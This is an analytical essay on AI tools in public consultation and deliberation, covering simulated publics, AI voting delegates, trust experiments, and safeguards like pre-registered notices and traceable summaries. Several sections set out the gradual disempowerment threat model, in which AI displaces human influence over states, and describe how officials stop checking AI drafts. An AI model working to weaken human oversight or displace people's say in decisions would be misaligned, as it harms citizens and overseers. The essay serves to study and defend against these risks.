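Suppose a minister wants to close small hospitals, and a simulated public supports the plan in one run out of five. If the minister runs the simulation ten times and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one favourable result is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The minister can then publish one favourable run, with a full transcript in which simulated patients and nurses give their reasons.

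An operator could rerun the Habermas Machine in much the same way, but its participants might notice a statement that misrepresented them, whereas a simulated public includes no real people who could complain. Someone would also find out if a minister held ten citizens' assemblies and published only the most helpful one. With simulations, the only evidence would be a record of the other nine runs, which is why the scholars who propose them want operators to disclose how many they carried out.

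Some software gives the same answer every time, but the minister could still change how it describes the simulated citizens. In a test by Jang and colleagues, 12% of simulated citizens chose one of two options on a question about climate technology when their descriptions included full life stories, compared with 76% when the descriptions included only basic demographic details. In the real survey, the figure was 51%. Either description would be easy to defend, so an official could pick the more convenient one without appearing to have done anything wrong.

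### The case for delegates, and for letting them vote

The best argument for delegates is that most people have no time to follow public decisions. Someone who works nights or cares for a relative may never attend a meeting, but could talk to an agent for half an hour at home, in her own language. Some of the Rotterdam officials valued this flexibility and thought residents might speak more freely in private interviews than in front of their neighbours.

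Reaching unheard groups still takes effort. Turnout in one Rotterdam election was 60% in one district and 21% in another, a gap that helped motivate Blom's project. Yet Blom recruited the 12 interviewees from personal contacts, mostly young adults with similar backgrounds. That was reasonable for testing the software, but a city that recruited the same way would only give people it could already reach another way to be heard.

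*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes much further and proposes giving every citizen an agent that reads each proposed law and votes according to her views. She could step in whenever she liked. Because the agents' votes would be binding, officials would have little room for post-rationalisation, but a mistake by the agents could become law.

Agents will make some mistakes. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (*AI and Collective Decisions*, 2026) had a model predict people's positions on three policies from 45-minute interviews. The model placed people on the correct side 82% of the time, although the interviews had covered those subjects.

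Such mistakes can change a result if they don't cancel out. Suppose 45% of citizens support a bill, four-fifths of the agents vote as their owners would, and the remaining fifth use their model's default answer. If the defaults split evenly, the bill gets 46% of the vote (36 points from the accurate agents and 10 from the rest) and still fails, but if they all favour the bill, it gets 56% and passes. Habermolt's automatic opinions are similar to one another, which suggests that agents might well share defaults. In that case, the company that trains the most popular model could have more influence over the law than any political party, perhaps unintentionally.

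Lavi assumes that developers will first solve technical problems such as bias, and focuses on the problems that would remain. False information could mislead millions of agents at once, so she wants separate, stricter procedures for changing fundamental laws. She admits that leaders would have to build the system and then surrender their own power to it, which she calls almost paradoxical. Less convincingly, she suggests that people may no longer need political anonymity once power is widely distributed. An agent's memory would record how its owner felt about everything, and an employer or a violent partner could misuse that record under any political system.

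### Can a machine be a partner in deliberation?

In the draft paper *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Pressly (2026) objects to AI agents as partners in deliberation, even if they argue better than people do. Pressly imagines a free, publicly owned chatbot that is patient, well informed and good at understanding others, and asks what it would still lack.

Citizens who deliberate are equals, and each could have been born in the other's position. They must all live under the resulting laws and can hold one another to account. None of this is true of a chatbot, which can't go to prison or lose a home. A person can also close the app when the conversation becomes tiresome, whereas fellow citizens are still there the next day. Pressly thinks giving a chatbot a life story wouldn't help, because it would still have no stake in the outcome. Pressly also warns that people who get used to agreeable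 chatbots may lose patience with other people.

A defender of Habermolt could reply that its agents are meant to be representatives, not partners. *Habermolt* says that they hold no perspectives of their own and only convey those of their users, who do have to live with the results. Lawyers and union officials already speak for people whose stakes they don't always share.

This reply works for an agent that delivers a message its owner has approved, but less well for one that chooses the topic, writes the opinion and ranks the alternatives while she is away. A client can sue a negligent lawyer and union members can vote out an official, but an agent's owner can only edit it or stop using it. The larger problem is that deliberation is supposed to give people a chance to change their minds. An agent works from what its owner said earlier, and she never hears the arguments that might have persuaded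 her. She may read the winning statement afterwards, but *Habermolt* cannot measure whether it changes what she thinks. The site currently collects and combines opinions, and there is little evidence that its users deliberate.

### Would people accept the results?

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy. Of these, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, while 49.7% preferred an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 9.5% would be comfortable sending an AI to a meeting in their place, although 26.6% would let one represent their arguments.

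Many people evidently think poorly of their representatives without wanting a machine to replace them. The survey recruited people online, and 67% were under 35, so the percentages don't describe any country's population. The answers could also change as people get used to AI delegates. Nearly half of those asked said they were kept from having a say partly by the belief that their view wouldn't change anything, and these people might not mind handing the task to an agent.

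A government also needs people to accept decisions they dislike, which political scientists call losers' consent. In an experiment with 181 American crowd workers, Fulay and colleagues tested whether AI could help secure this consent. Participants voted on three proposals, including a $30 hourly minimum wage. About half then explored a display of people whom an AI had interviewed earlier. The display arranged interviewees by how much support a model predicted from their interviews, and participants could listen to recordings of interviewees describing their lives. All participants then learned that the decision had gone against them.

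Those who saw the display trusted the decisions more, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and felt they understood them better. There was weaker evidence that they were also somewhat more willing to comply. Their views on the policies didn't change. Giving an interview made people feel more heard, but had no clear effect on trust.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants losing voters to feel respected, but the researchers had fixed every outcome in advance and chose which profiles each participant saw so that average support would match it. People who favoured a higher minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw the reverse. This was a sensible way to study how people react to losing, and no real policy was at stake. The experiment also shows how post-rationalisation could succeed, since a selection of genuine voices made people trust a decision more, although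 the speakers had no part in making it. One participant suspected that the percentages weren't real, but felt reassured after finding their own recording in the display.

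## How citizens could lose their hold on the state step by step

Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens can vote them out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments' need for people's work, taxes and cooperation may matter even more. If AI supplies these instead, elections and consultations could continue but have less and less effect. They think gradual disempowerment could end in human extinction, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Revel and Pénigaud have a narrower worry, that people will let a system's output replace their own will.

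### Why governments need their citizens

Historically, according to the theory, states that needed soldiers, taxpayers and skilled workers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictatorships need people to staff the police and the army, and those people sometimes refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues contrast states that depend on their people with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Because these governments barely tax their citizens, they have less reason to listen to them.

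| What the state needs | How this gives people influence | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | The government benefits when people are educated and productive | Most revenue could come from the profits of highly automated companies |
| Police and soldiers | They can refuse orders, and the government can't antagonise them too much | Surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace many of them |
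| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement, and others can question them | AI could draft and interpret laws too complex for people to follow |

The first two columns describe well-documented history. Researchers have also found weaker accountability in many oil-rich states, although Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The comparison between oil and AI is an inference, and the last column is a forecast.

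Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to adopt AI because it is cheaper, because rival states are using it, and because software doesn't form independent power bases as officials can. At first the results might look excellent, with less crime, less corruption and better public services. Politicians would still make the decisions, but they would ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Public consultations and protests, among other things, might lose their effect. In the paper's most extreme scenario, the state comes to treat human involvement as a source of delay and error, and removes it.

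### How losses in one area could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence one another in harmful ways as well as keep one another in check. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise lobby for rules that let it replace more of them, then use the extra profits to lobby again.

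Culture would add to the problem. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail, which limited how harmful ideas could become. AI systems could create and spread ideas without this limit. They could also help companies persuade the public that further automation is desirable.

Solving a problem in one area can create another elsewhere. If wages collapsed, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for their income, and it would no longer depend on them for revenue. Taxpayers can cause a government serious trouble by refusing to cooperate, but citizens living on its payments would have much less to withhold.

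Kulveit and colleagues suggest monitoring the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. They put the American figure at around 60% and say it has been stable for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) cites Commerce Department data showing pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter.

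These figures use different definitions and datasets, so the labour share hasn't necessarily fallen by seven points from the paper's 60%. The bureau's series covers businesses outside farming, while gross domestic income covers the whole economy. Within the bureau's series, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a fall of 1.6% from a year earlier. But the labour share has been falling for decades. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes this to weaker unions, the movement of manufacturing abroad and, more recently, automation, with AI as a potential factor. AI's part in the decline is still uncertain.

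The labour share is also an imperfect measure of political influence. According to the theory, governments listen to people whose taxes they need, so the proportion of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages would be a more direct measure.

### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. The first is to measure the problem better, including by tracking how complex laws have become and how much of a role AI plays in making policy. The second is to limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to avoid a rule the more money it costs them. Countries that adopted strict limits might also fall behind those that didn't.

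The third response is to strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for their interests. The fourth is research into how whole societies of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

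Some of these remedies closely resemble the tools that might contribute to the problem. Habermolt's agents are AI delegates, and the Habermas Machine is an attempt at a faster democratic process. Kulveit and colleagues say it is an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people exercise influence from AI that replaces their influence. They also warn that giving citizens more direct power might not be enough, because whoever shaped the culture could then shape the votes.

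### Could people keep power by owning things?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that AI could eliminate wages but doubts that people would therefore lose their economic power. People would still own companies and other assets, and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and distribute the proceeds. Davidson sees no reason competition would force people to let AI own property, because an owner can let a system run a business without giving it the profits.

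Davidson instead expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that, if developers can make AI systems do what people want, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He describes these as rough notes from a couple of days' work, so the number is more an indication of how strongly he holds this view than a measurement of risk.

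Defenders of the theory answer that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments or government payments can't. Defenders also point out that people can formally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although he no longer decides how the government spends it. The example is imperfect because English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war against one and executed him, and later helped overthrow another.

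Davidson's objection is persuasive against the claim that all of humanity will lose power, but if a few shareholders, executives and officials keep control, most citizens will still have lost their influence over the state. Davidson agrees that governments might stop serving people whose labour they don't need. Voters could try to prevent this by passing laws that spread ownership widely, but they would need to do so while politicians still depended on them.

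Davidson also thinks society can leave much of the work until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help. That would be good advice if people's ability to respond stayed the same, but the theory predicts that it will decline. Early evidence about whether it is declining is therefore very important.

### Did citizens ever have control?

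In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He argues that an individual has almost no power against a united society, yet most people are safe because societies rarely unite against them. He expects AI to be similar, with many competing systems, widespread human ownership and plenty of checks and balances. AI systems in China and America, for example, seem unlikely to collude.

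The theory doesn't require collusion, however. Companies and governments can each replace people for their own reasons, and competition might even speed this up.

Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, accept that policy already tends to follow power, citing a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 American policy questions. It found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions serve people to some degree, and even limited influence can decline. But if citizens had little influence to begin with, researchers will struggle to show that AI reduced it.

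Consultations have the same problem. In the Spanish study of participatory processes, local authorities would probably have carried out many of the successful proposals anyway. So anyone who finds that an AI consultation has little effect on policy needs to know how much effect the old paper version had.

### The missing resistance

Petr Jedlička (2026) makes a more sociological objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, accusing Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. They describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse, but hardly any that would slow it down. In their account, people watch their influence disappear without organising to stop it.

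History suggests that people would react. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those who lost jobs to earlier machines.

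Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's government tightly controls both technology and public debate, and the United States relies much more on voluntary rules. Some countries could therefore change course while others continued. Fear of such a future might also lead people to rebel before the technology that would bring it about exists.

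This is a fair criticism of the theory's predictions. Kulveit and colleagues identify pressures without estimating their strength, so it isn't clear why they should defeat every form of opposition. They consider revolt, but mainly to argue that AI surveillance could prevent it. Yet Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely resistance is to succeed either, and acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance also depends on people who know how to organise and who notice that they are losing influence, and a well-run but ineffective consultation might make them less likely to notice.

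### The Chancellor Trap

In 1380 the first Ming emperor of China abolished the post of chief minister so that he could rule alone. The paperwork was too much for one person, and a group of secretaries began attaching a suggested reply to each document. The emperor could always reject a draft and write his own reply, but approving it was much easier, so the secretaries' drafts increasingly became the decisions.

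Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses this history to distinguish the formal right to decide from practical control over what gets decided. AI systems that find documents, summarise them and draft recommendations could take over the secretaries' role. Officials would still sign everything and remain legally responsible, but most of the judgement would happen before the draft reached them. The secretaries could pursue their own interests, but this could happen even with software that has none, as long as its drafts are easier to approve than to check.

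Niu cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a modern example. The tax authority used software to identify possible fraud that counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory examine each case, but in practice they presumed that the families it flagged were guilty. This is good evidence that people can have the authority to overrule a system and fail to use it. But the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, also blamed rigid enforcement, weak safeguards and the lack of effective remedies.

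The paper's statistical evidence is much weaker. Niu used data from ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024 to examine whether digital government makes AI failures less visible. A United Nations index rates each country's online public services from 0 to 1. A 0.1 rise in a country's score was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the following year. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result from a second method passed the threshold, but that method could use only six of the countries.

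Niu interprets this to mean that efficient administrations deal with failures internally, before the public hears about them. Niu acknowledges that the data can't rule out another explanation, that these administrations may have fewer failures. To separate the two, Niu tested whether digital government was also associated with a lower rate of incidents once some had come to light, and found no clear relationship. But this test used the same 80 observations as the first, which suggests that it also included years with no incidents.

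The UN publishes its index only every two years, so the annual data contain fewer separate measurements than they appear to. The incident database also covers private companies, whose failures may have little to do with a government's website. Niu calls the exercise a "plausibility probe", which seems right. The exercise doesn't measure whether officials approve drafts without reading them, and it doesn't examine consultations.

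### Four ways to lose influence inside a consultation

A consultation could lose its influence long before AI replaced most workers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that the problems they describe don't require full automation, because AI is already changing how hard it is to take part in public decisions and oversee them.

Officials may stop checking the summaries they approve as the software that writes them improves, even if they are diligent. Suppose it takes a day to check a summary against the original responses, and one summary in ten contains a serious error. A department that checks every summary will spend about ten days on each error it finds. If better software reduces the error rate to one summary in 100, that rises to about 100 days. A manager will then find it hard to justify checking, even though the remaining errors could change a policy.

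Researchers have observed this kind of deference in experiments and workplaces. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, for instance, a lawyer filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. There is less evidence of such deference in consultations. Staff in the Scottish trial of Consult reviewed responses very quickly, but they looked at all of them, so the claim that officials will stop looking altogether is a forecast.

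Officials could also miss options before anyone votes or decides. According to Niu, many AI systems answer a question by retrieving only the documents that most closely resemble it. If an official asks for ways to improve the regulation of water companies, the system might retrieve the ten closest documents from an archive of thousands. A proposal for public ownership might rank thirtieth because it uses different language. It wouldn't appear in the summary, and the official would have no reason to suspect that it had been left out.

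Governments already restrict the options without AI, as when the French government ruled out the wealth tax and the British government ruled out nationalisation. Those exclusions were public, so people could object to them, but an exclusion caused by a search ranking may be invisible even to the people running the consultation. Retrieval systems necessarily leave documents out, but the claim that this has narrowed the choices in any real consultation is an inference.

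A third loss would be the practice citizens get when they write their own objections. They have to work out what they think, anticipate the reply and perhaps ask their neighbours for help, and an AI agent could do all this for them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing that people put less effort into questioning a problem's framing when they work with language models. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with help from an opinionated model moved towards its views.

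These studies observed short-term effects on individuals. Nobody has shown that AI consultations cause citizens to lose political skills over several years. Most people rarely respond to consultations, so they have little practice to lose. The greater danger may be losing the few who organise everyone else. A residents' association might have one member who reads planning documents and another who persuades people to attend meetings. If their neighbours send AI agents instead of taking part themselves, the association may not find anyone to replace these two when they retire.

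Finally, governments could close the channels staffed by people. Suppose a council spends £100,000 a year on staff who hold meetings and help people respond, and 10,000 residents use the service, so each response costs £10. If 9,000 of them switch to a chatbot and the staff costs stay the same, each remaining response costs £100. The service now looks wasteful, although it is just as good as before and the people who still use it may need it most. If the council then closes it, the remaining users have to use the chatbot or not respond.

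AI-written submissions could add to the pressure. After the 2020 election, activists flooded American election offices with requests for records, and places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections. AI makes such floods much easier to produce. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect some agencies to react by adding complicated forms, charging for priority service, or narrowing their duty to respond. Offices have already been overloaded, but the widespread closure of human channels is another forecast.

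These losses could reinforce one another. If residents suspect that nobody reads their comments, they have less reason to write careful ones. Officials then have less reason to read them, and a cheaper automated service would become easier to defend.

### How a failing consultation could look better

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop in which people send in their views, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public learns what happened and responds. AI can improve the first and last steps while weakening their connection to the decision. For example, a council that consults on 20 proposals a year might introduce AI tools to help.

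| | Before AI | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Languages available | 1 | 12 |
| Time to publish a summary | 4 months | 1 week |
| Participants who were satisfied | 55% | 80% |
| Proposals that changed because of the responses | 4 | 1 |

Every figure except the last has improved, and the council could honestly publish the improved ones. It probably wouldn't publish the last one, because calculating it requires knowing what officials would have done without the consultation. The council might not notice the decline. Its officials could have stopped reading individual responses to save time, and the summaries might be too general to conflict with any particular plan.

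These numbers are invented, and the consultations in France, Taiwan and Britain provide no comparable figures over time. But Fulay and colleagues' experiment showed that people can come to trust decisions they had no influence over.

A fall in complaints about consultations can also be misleading, because participants may be happier or may have concluded that complaining is pointless. Niu similarly argues that an administration that hides its AI failures can leave the same clean public record as one that fixes them.

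Gradual disempowerment and post-rationalisation overlap here. An official who wants to justify a decision will find 20,000 responses in 12 languages more useful than 2,000 in one. But citizens could lose influence in the same way even if every official were sincere and believed the new system was an improvement.

### Could AI give citizens more power?

Davidson objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI must reduce people's control. Human officials can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI system that reliably pursued people's interests might give them more of what they want. He suggests that giving everyone an AI system to represent their political interests could solve many problems of oversight.

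Much depends on whose interests an assistant serves. A department's assistant will probably follow the department's instructions, even if it is polite and accurate. A resident's own assistant could read a 300-page proposal overnight, find the paragraph that affects her street and help her contact others who object. This would strengthen the abilities that people might otherwise lose, provided she still took part herself.

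Better arguments need some way to affect the decision. In the United States they have one, because agencies must answer significant comments. Where officials are free to ignore comments, the same software would help people write much better letters but wouldn't give officials a reason to act on them.

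## Safeguards in the design and running of a consultation

Organisers can add safeguards before a consultation opens, while it runs and after it has produced a result. Some keep people involved in work that software might otherwise take over, which guards mainly against gradual disempowerment. Others make it harder for officials to hide a decision they have already made.

### Workshops that slowed an AI tool down

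In late 2024 about 70 people in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin tried an AI tool that its designers had deliberately made awkward to use. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, call the approach "democracy-in-the-loop". The name adapts "human-in-the-loop", in which one person supervises an automated system. They object that one person can't represent a divided society and often lacks the power to question the system's purpose. They want groups of citizens to supervise the system instead, and to keep arguing about how it should work while they use it.

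The workshops lasted two and a half to five hours. Participants met face to face to discuss how the EU could support workers fairly as AI changes the labour market. They consulted a chatbot, built on GPT-4, that played an expert and drew on ten academic papers, ten policy documents and ten news articles. The designers added several obstacles, which they call "meaningful frictions".

Participants first answered 30 questions about technology, society and economics. The software used their answers to put each of them in one of eight categories, such as "worker advocate" or "market proponent", and the category affected how the chatbot framed its replies. Participants could see their category and object to it, whereas many websites profile their users without showing them the result. Many participants objected that the categories were polarising and too simple.

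Participants could also see the chatbot's sources and choose among them. In Kraków they dismissed sources from government agencies, while in Madrid they were uneasy about news media.

Participants could question the chatbot only as a group. They had to agree on one question, which a facilitator typed in, and the answer appeared on a shared screen. Negotiating the wording led them to discuss what they wanted to know and the assumptions in each version of the question.

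The chatbot replied with one-page policy briefs in flat, official language, a style the designers chose to provoke criticism. Participants asked what the briefs omitted and why some sources counted for more than others. In Madrid and Kraków, they also asked about local problems, but the chatbot couldn't answer those questions.

### How much four workshops can establish

Ohren and colleagues relied on field notes and hour-long conversations with the facilitators afterwards. They report no before-and-after survey of participants and no similar workshop without the obstacles. It is therefore unclear whether the obstacles made people critical or good facilitators would have had the same effect without them. A better test would randomly assign groups to shared or private prompts, plant the same error in the chatbot's answers and count how many groups noticed it.

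The participants weren't typical of the public either. Half of the 30 or so people in Brussels came from policymaking bodies, the Dublin group worked in technology and design, and the Kraków group were economics students. The 12 people in Madrid came through an NGO and had backgrounds in community education. The disagreement between Madrid and Kraków about which sources to trust might reflect these differences in background as much as national ones.

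Two of the four researchers belong to the Democratic Society, which designed the workshops, so an independent evaluation would carry more weight. Their account is also slightly inconsistent. They conclude that participants responded to the obstacles with curiosity instead of frustration, but mention that some unplanned glitches were "more frustrating than fruitful".

The workshops show that such sessions are feasible and that people will criticise an AI's answer when the format encourages it. They can't show how common such criticism would be or whether the habit would last. GPT-4's answers also had weaknesses that participants could find. A current model would probably write a more convincing brief, and people might question it less even if it left out something important.

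Deliberate friction addresses disempowerment by interrupting the habit of accepting whatever the software produces. It does little about post-rationalisation, and the workshops couldn't have tested whether it does, since they didn't feed into any official decision. A ministry could copy the quiz and the shared screen and still ignore everything the group said. It could also use friction against its opponents, for example by recording an objection only if a whole group agrees on the wording, while letting supporters register support by clicking a button. Ohren and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the obstacles holds power over the participants.

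*Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) mostly uses "friction" to mean barriers that AI should remove, such as technical language and information overload. But it also recommends friction that stops people from going straight to an AI's conclusion. It sensibly follows from this argument that a consultation should make information easier to get but leave people to weigh it themselves. For example, it should provide translations to people who need them, because they gain nothing from struggling without one.

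### Which tasks to leave to people

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) applies DemocracyNext's test of whether a process leaves people more capable to seven skills. It calls these skills "muscles" because, it argues, people lose them without practice. It also borrows the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive tools. A tool is complementary if people keep the skill without the tool, as people who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, and competitive if the skill declines.

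| Skill | Competitive use of AI | Complementary use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Infers a participant's opinion from her demographic data | Asks her to explain her values and notice where they conflict |
| Reasoning | Weighs the arguments for her | Turns a long briefing into audio or video |
| Dialogue | Writes her contribution | Translates what other people say as they speak |
| Vulnerability (sharing feelings and tolerating conflict) | Softens harsh language | Points out an objection that the group has passed over |
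| Collaboration | Gives the group a finished summary of its views | Offers a rough summary for the group to revise |
| Imagination | Describes a future for the group to discuss | Finds earlier attempts to solve similar problems |
| Facilitation | Decides who speaks and for how long | Reminds a new facilitator that someone hasn't spoken |

The same tool can support or undermine participants' own thinking. In Japan, assembly members have used an app called Cartographer to work out what they think after hearing an expert and before talking to one another. One of its developers, Shutaro Aoyama, warns that such a tool could become "ventriloquism with good UX", in which the software composes a coherent opinion and the user mistakes it for her own.

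This approach is meant to address disempowerment, but there is little evidence yet on how these tools affect the seven skills. Chwalisz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it. The experiment measured a short-term effect on individuals and did not study groups deliberating together. They acknowledge that many of the tools have not been tested in this way, so they often had to infer the likely effects. Until researchers can measure the skills, a council could call almost any tool complementary and nobody could prove it wrong.

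Assemblies also train very few people. Chwalisz and colleagues count just over 1,000 such processes worldwide. Even if every one had 200 members, only about 200,000 people would have taken part. To affect a whole country's political skills, the same approach would have to spread to schools, workplaces and associations, as Chwalisz and colleagues hope it will.

### Before the consultation opens

An authority can guard against post-rationalisation quite cheaply by publishing a dated notice before it asks for views. The notice would state the question, the options already ruled out, how responses will be aggregated and what the authority will do with the result. Medical researchers similarly register their trials in advance so that they can't choose whichever measure of success turns out best. The notice needs to be specific enough for an outsider to tell if the authority departs from it.

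| Item | Vague notice | Checkable notice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Tell us about transport" | "Should we charge drivers £5 to enter the centre on weekdays?" |
| Excluded options | None mentioned | "We have ruled out free buses because they would cost £9 million a year" |
| Aggregation rule | "AI will help us analyse responses" | Names the model, includes its instructions and promises to report every theme that 1% of people raise, with the numbers for and against |
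| Use of the result | "We will consider your views" | "We will answer every reported theme by 1 June and vote on 12 June" |

The vague notice is a formality, because nothing the council does could break it. The checkable one stops the council from trying several models or rules and publishing the most convenient result. It also shows which options the council has excluded, so people can object to their exclusion, though the council can still write the question around a policy it has already chosen. The council could go further, as the Democracy Levels framework suggests, and state in advance the only grounds on which it would reject the result.

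The authority also needs to secure access to the software before it signs a contract. Weinberg warns that public bodies routinely waive their right to audit a supplier's algorithms or use it poorly. Without this access, a council can't publish the tool's instructions or explain its mistakes.

Weinberg also wants tools to be independently tested before use, and public bodies barred from using any that preserve dissenting and uncommon views less well than human analysts do. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gives good reason to test for this. Researchers had language models summarise 1,000 opinions and asked the people who wrote them whether they considered their own view a minority one. All the models represented the minority opinions less well than the others.

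Such tools have no established certification standard, although there are international norms for monitoring election technology. Human analysts also disagree with one another, so the pass mark would depend on which analysts the testers used. A supplier could tune its product to do well on a familiar test, but using new test material each time would make this harder.

### While the software is analysing the responses

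A tool can attach evidence to each finding. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for analysing the 4,325 responses to an EU consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, which covered subjects such as addictive design and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The system links every item it extracts to an exact quotation and records each step from the original response to the finding. An official who claimed that people had raised a point could show where they raised it.

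Linking each finding to the responses behind it protects against invented evidence, but it can't reveal what the system left out, because an argument that the system never extracted has no link. A participant must also be able to look up her response and see which findings it contributed to. Traceability becomes a formality if the authority publishes thousands of links that nobody opens, or illustrates a theme with one sympathetic quotation when most people who raised it were complaining.

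A result is easier to trace when a participant wrote it. Enríquez and colleagues distinguish software that finds agreement among people's own statements, as Polis does, from software that writes a new statement, as the Habermas Machine does. They think the second kind risks replacing deliberation. The OECD also warns that AI-written consensus statements may propose "central options" that oversimplify the debate.

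Another safeguard is to run several analyses and publish all of them. *When Models Disagree* (2026) argues that the usual evaluation methods can't establish whether a model's interpretation is faithful to what people submitted. It uses 1,260 comments on an American rule about what food shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. Officials can be somewhat more confident that 20% of respondents raised an objection if three different models all produce that figure. If the models produce 8%, 15% and 25%, someone needs to read the disputed responses.

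Running several analyses helps with both risks, because officials can't treat one output as the obvious truth or quietly discard the others. Three runs of the same model, however, would offer little protection against errors they share. Several analyses also give officials more figures to choose from when they write a press release. To prevent selective quoting, the authority would have to say in advance which analysis will supply the headline figure, or promise always to quote the range.

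Enríquez and colleagues also recommend human validation of AI-generated content. This addresses disempowerment, but staff can approve hundreds of labels without thinking about them. The OECD adds that officials who lack technical skills may be unable to recognise incorrect results. A department could check its reviewers by secretly planting errors. Suppose it puts 20 wrong labels into a large batch, and the reviewers find five of them, or a quarter, along with 30 genuine errors. If the genuine errors were equally hard to spot, the batch contained about 120 of them, and about 90 remain.

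### Letting participants check the summary

Weinberg proposes that organisers return the summary to participants for correction before officials receive it. A citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, did something similar. Its 40 members deliberated in seven languages and received a facilitator-reviewed summary in their own language at the end of the day. Chwalisz and colleagues present this as a good use of AI because it gave the group a shared text to revise. One of them co-founded Dembrane, which made the tool, and they don't report how many errors members found or how much of the text members changed.

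Checking a summary may also be a poor substitute for writing one. Facilitators told DemocracyNext that energy drained from the room when software sorted the group's ideas, and one called the sorting "the heart of the process". In an assembly, members could sort the ideas themselves, then compare their version with the software's, though this would be impractical with 10,000 online responses.

People may also be bad at noticing bias in their own favour. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which participants considered a chatbot unbiased if it agreed with them and biased if it disagreed, although the two chatbots were equally biased in opposite directions. If most participants support a policy, they may approve a summary that exaggerates support for it and complain about an accurate one.

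A general question such as "Is this summary fair?" is likely to become a formality, especially if only a few enthusiasts reply. It is better to ask each participant whether the software labelled their own response correctly, because they know best what they meant. The organisers could also ask those who opposed the policy to check the section about opposition. These checks protect people from being misrepresented, and so from losing influence to the software, but officials who have already made up their minds can ignore even an accurate summary.

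### Answering the public and correcting mistakes

A duty to respond, like the one Taiwan's ministers accepted and the one American law imposes, mainly counters selective uptake. *When Models Disagree* cites research showing that American agencies routinely adjust proposed rules in response to comments, so the duty isn't always a formality.

The duty can easily become a formality. "We have carefully considered this point" fits any objection, and a language model could write 10,000 variations of it. A useful answer would state the objection in terms its supporters accept, give the evidence against it, name the official responsible and appear before the decision takes effect. Even then, an official who had already decided could write a good answer. The American rule against reasons supplied after a decision has the same weakness.

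It would help if a council published its preferred plan with the consultation question, so that outsiders could later compare it with the final plan and count the changes. The council could get around this by adding a few unpopular measures it never intended to keep, then dropping them and presenting this as a concession. This would be easier to detect if the council also had to publish earlier drafts.

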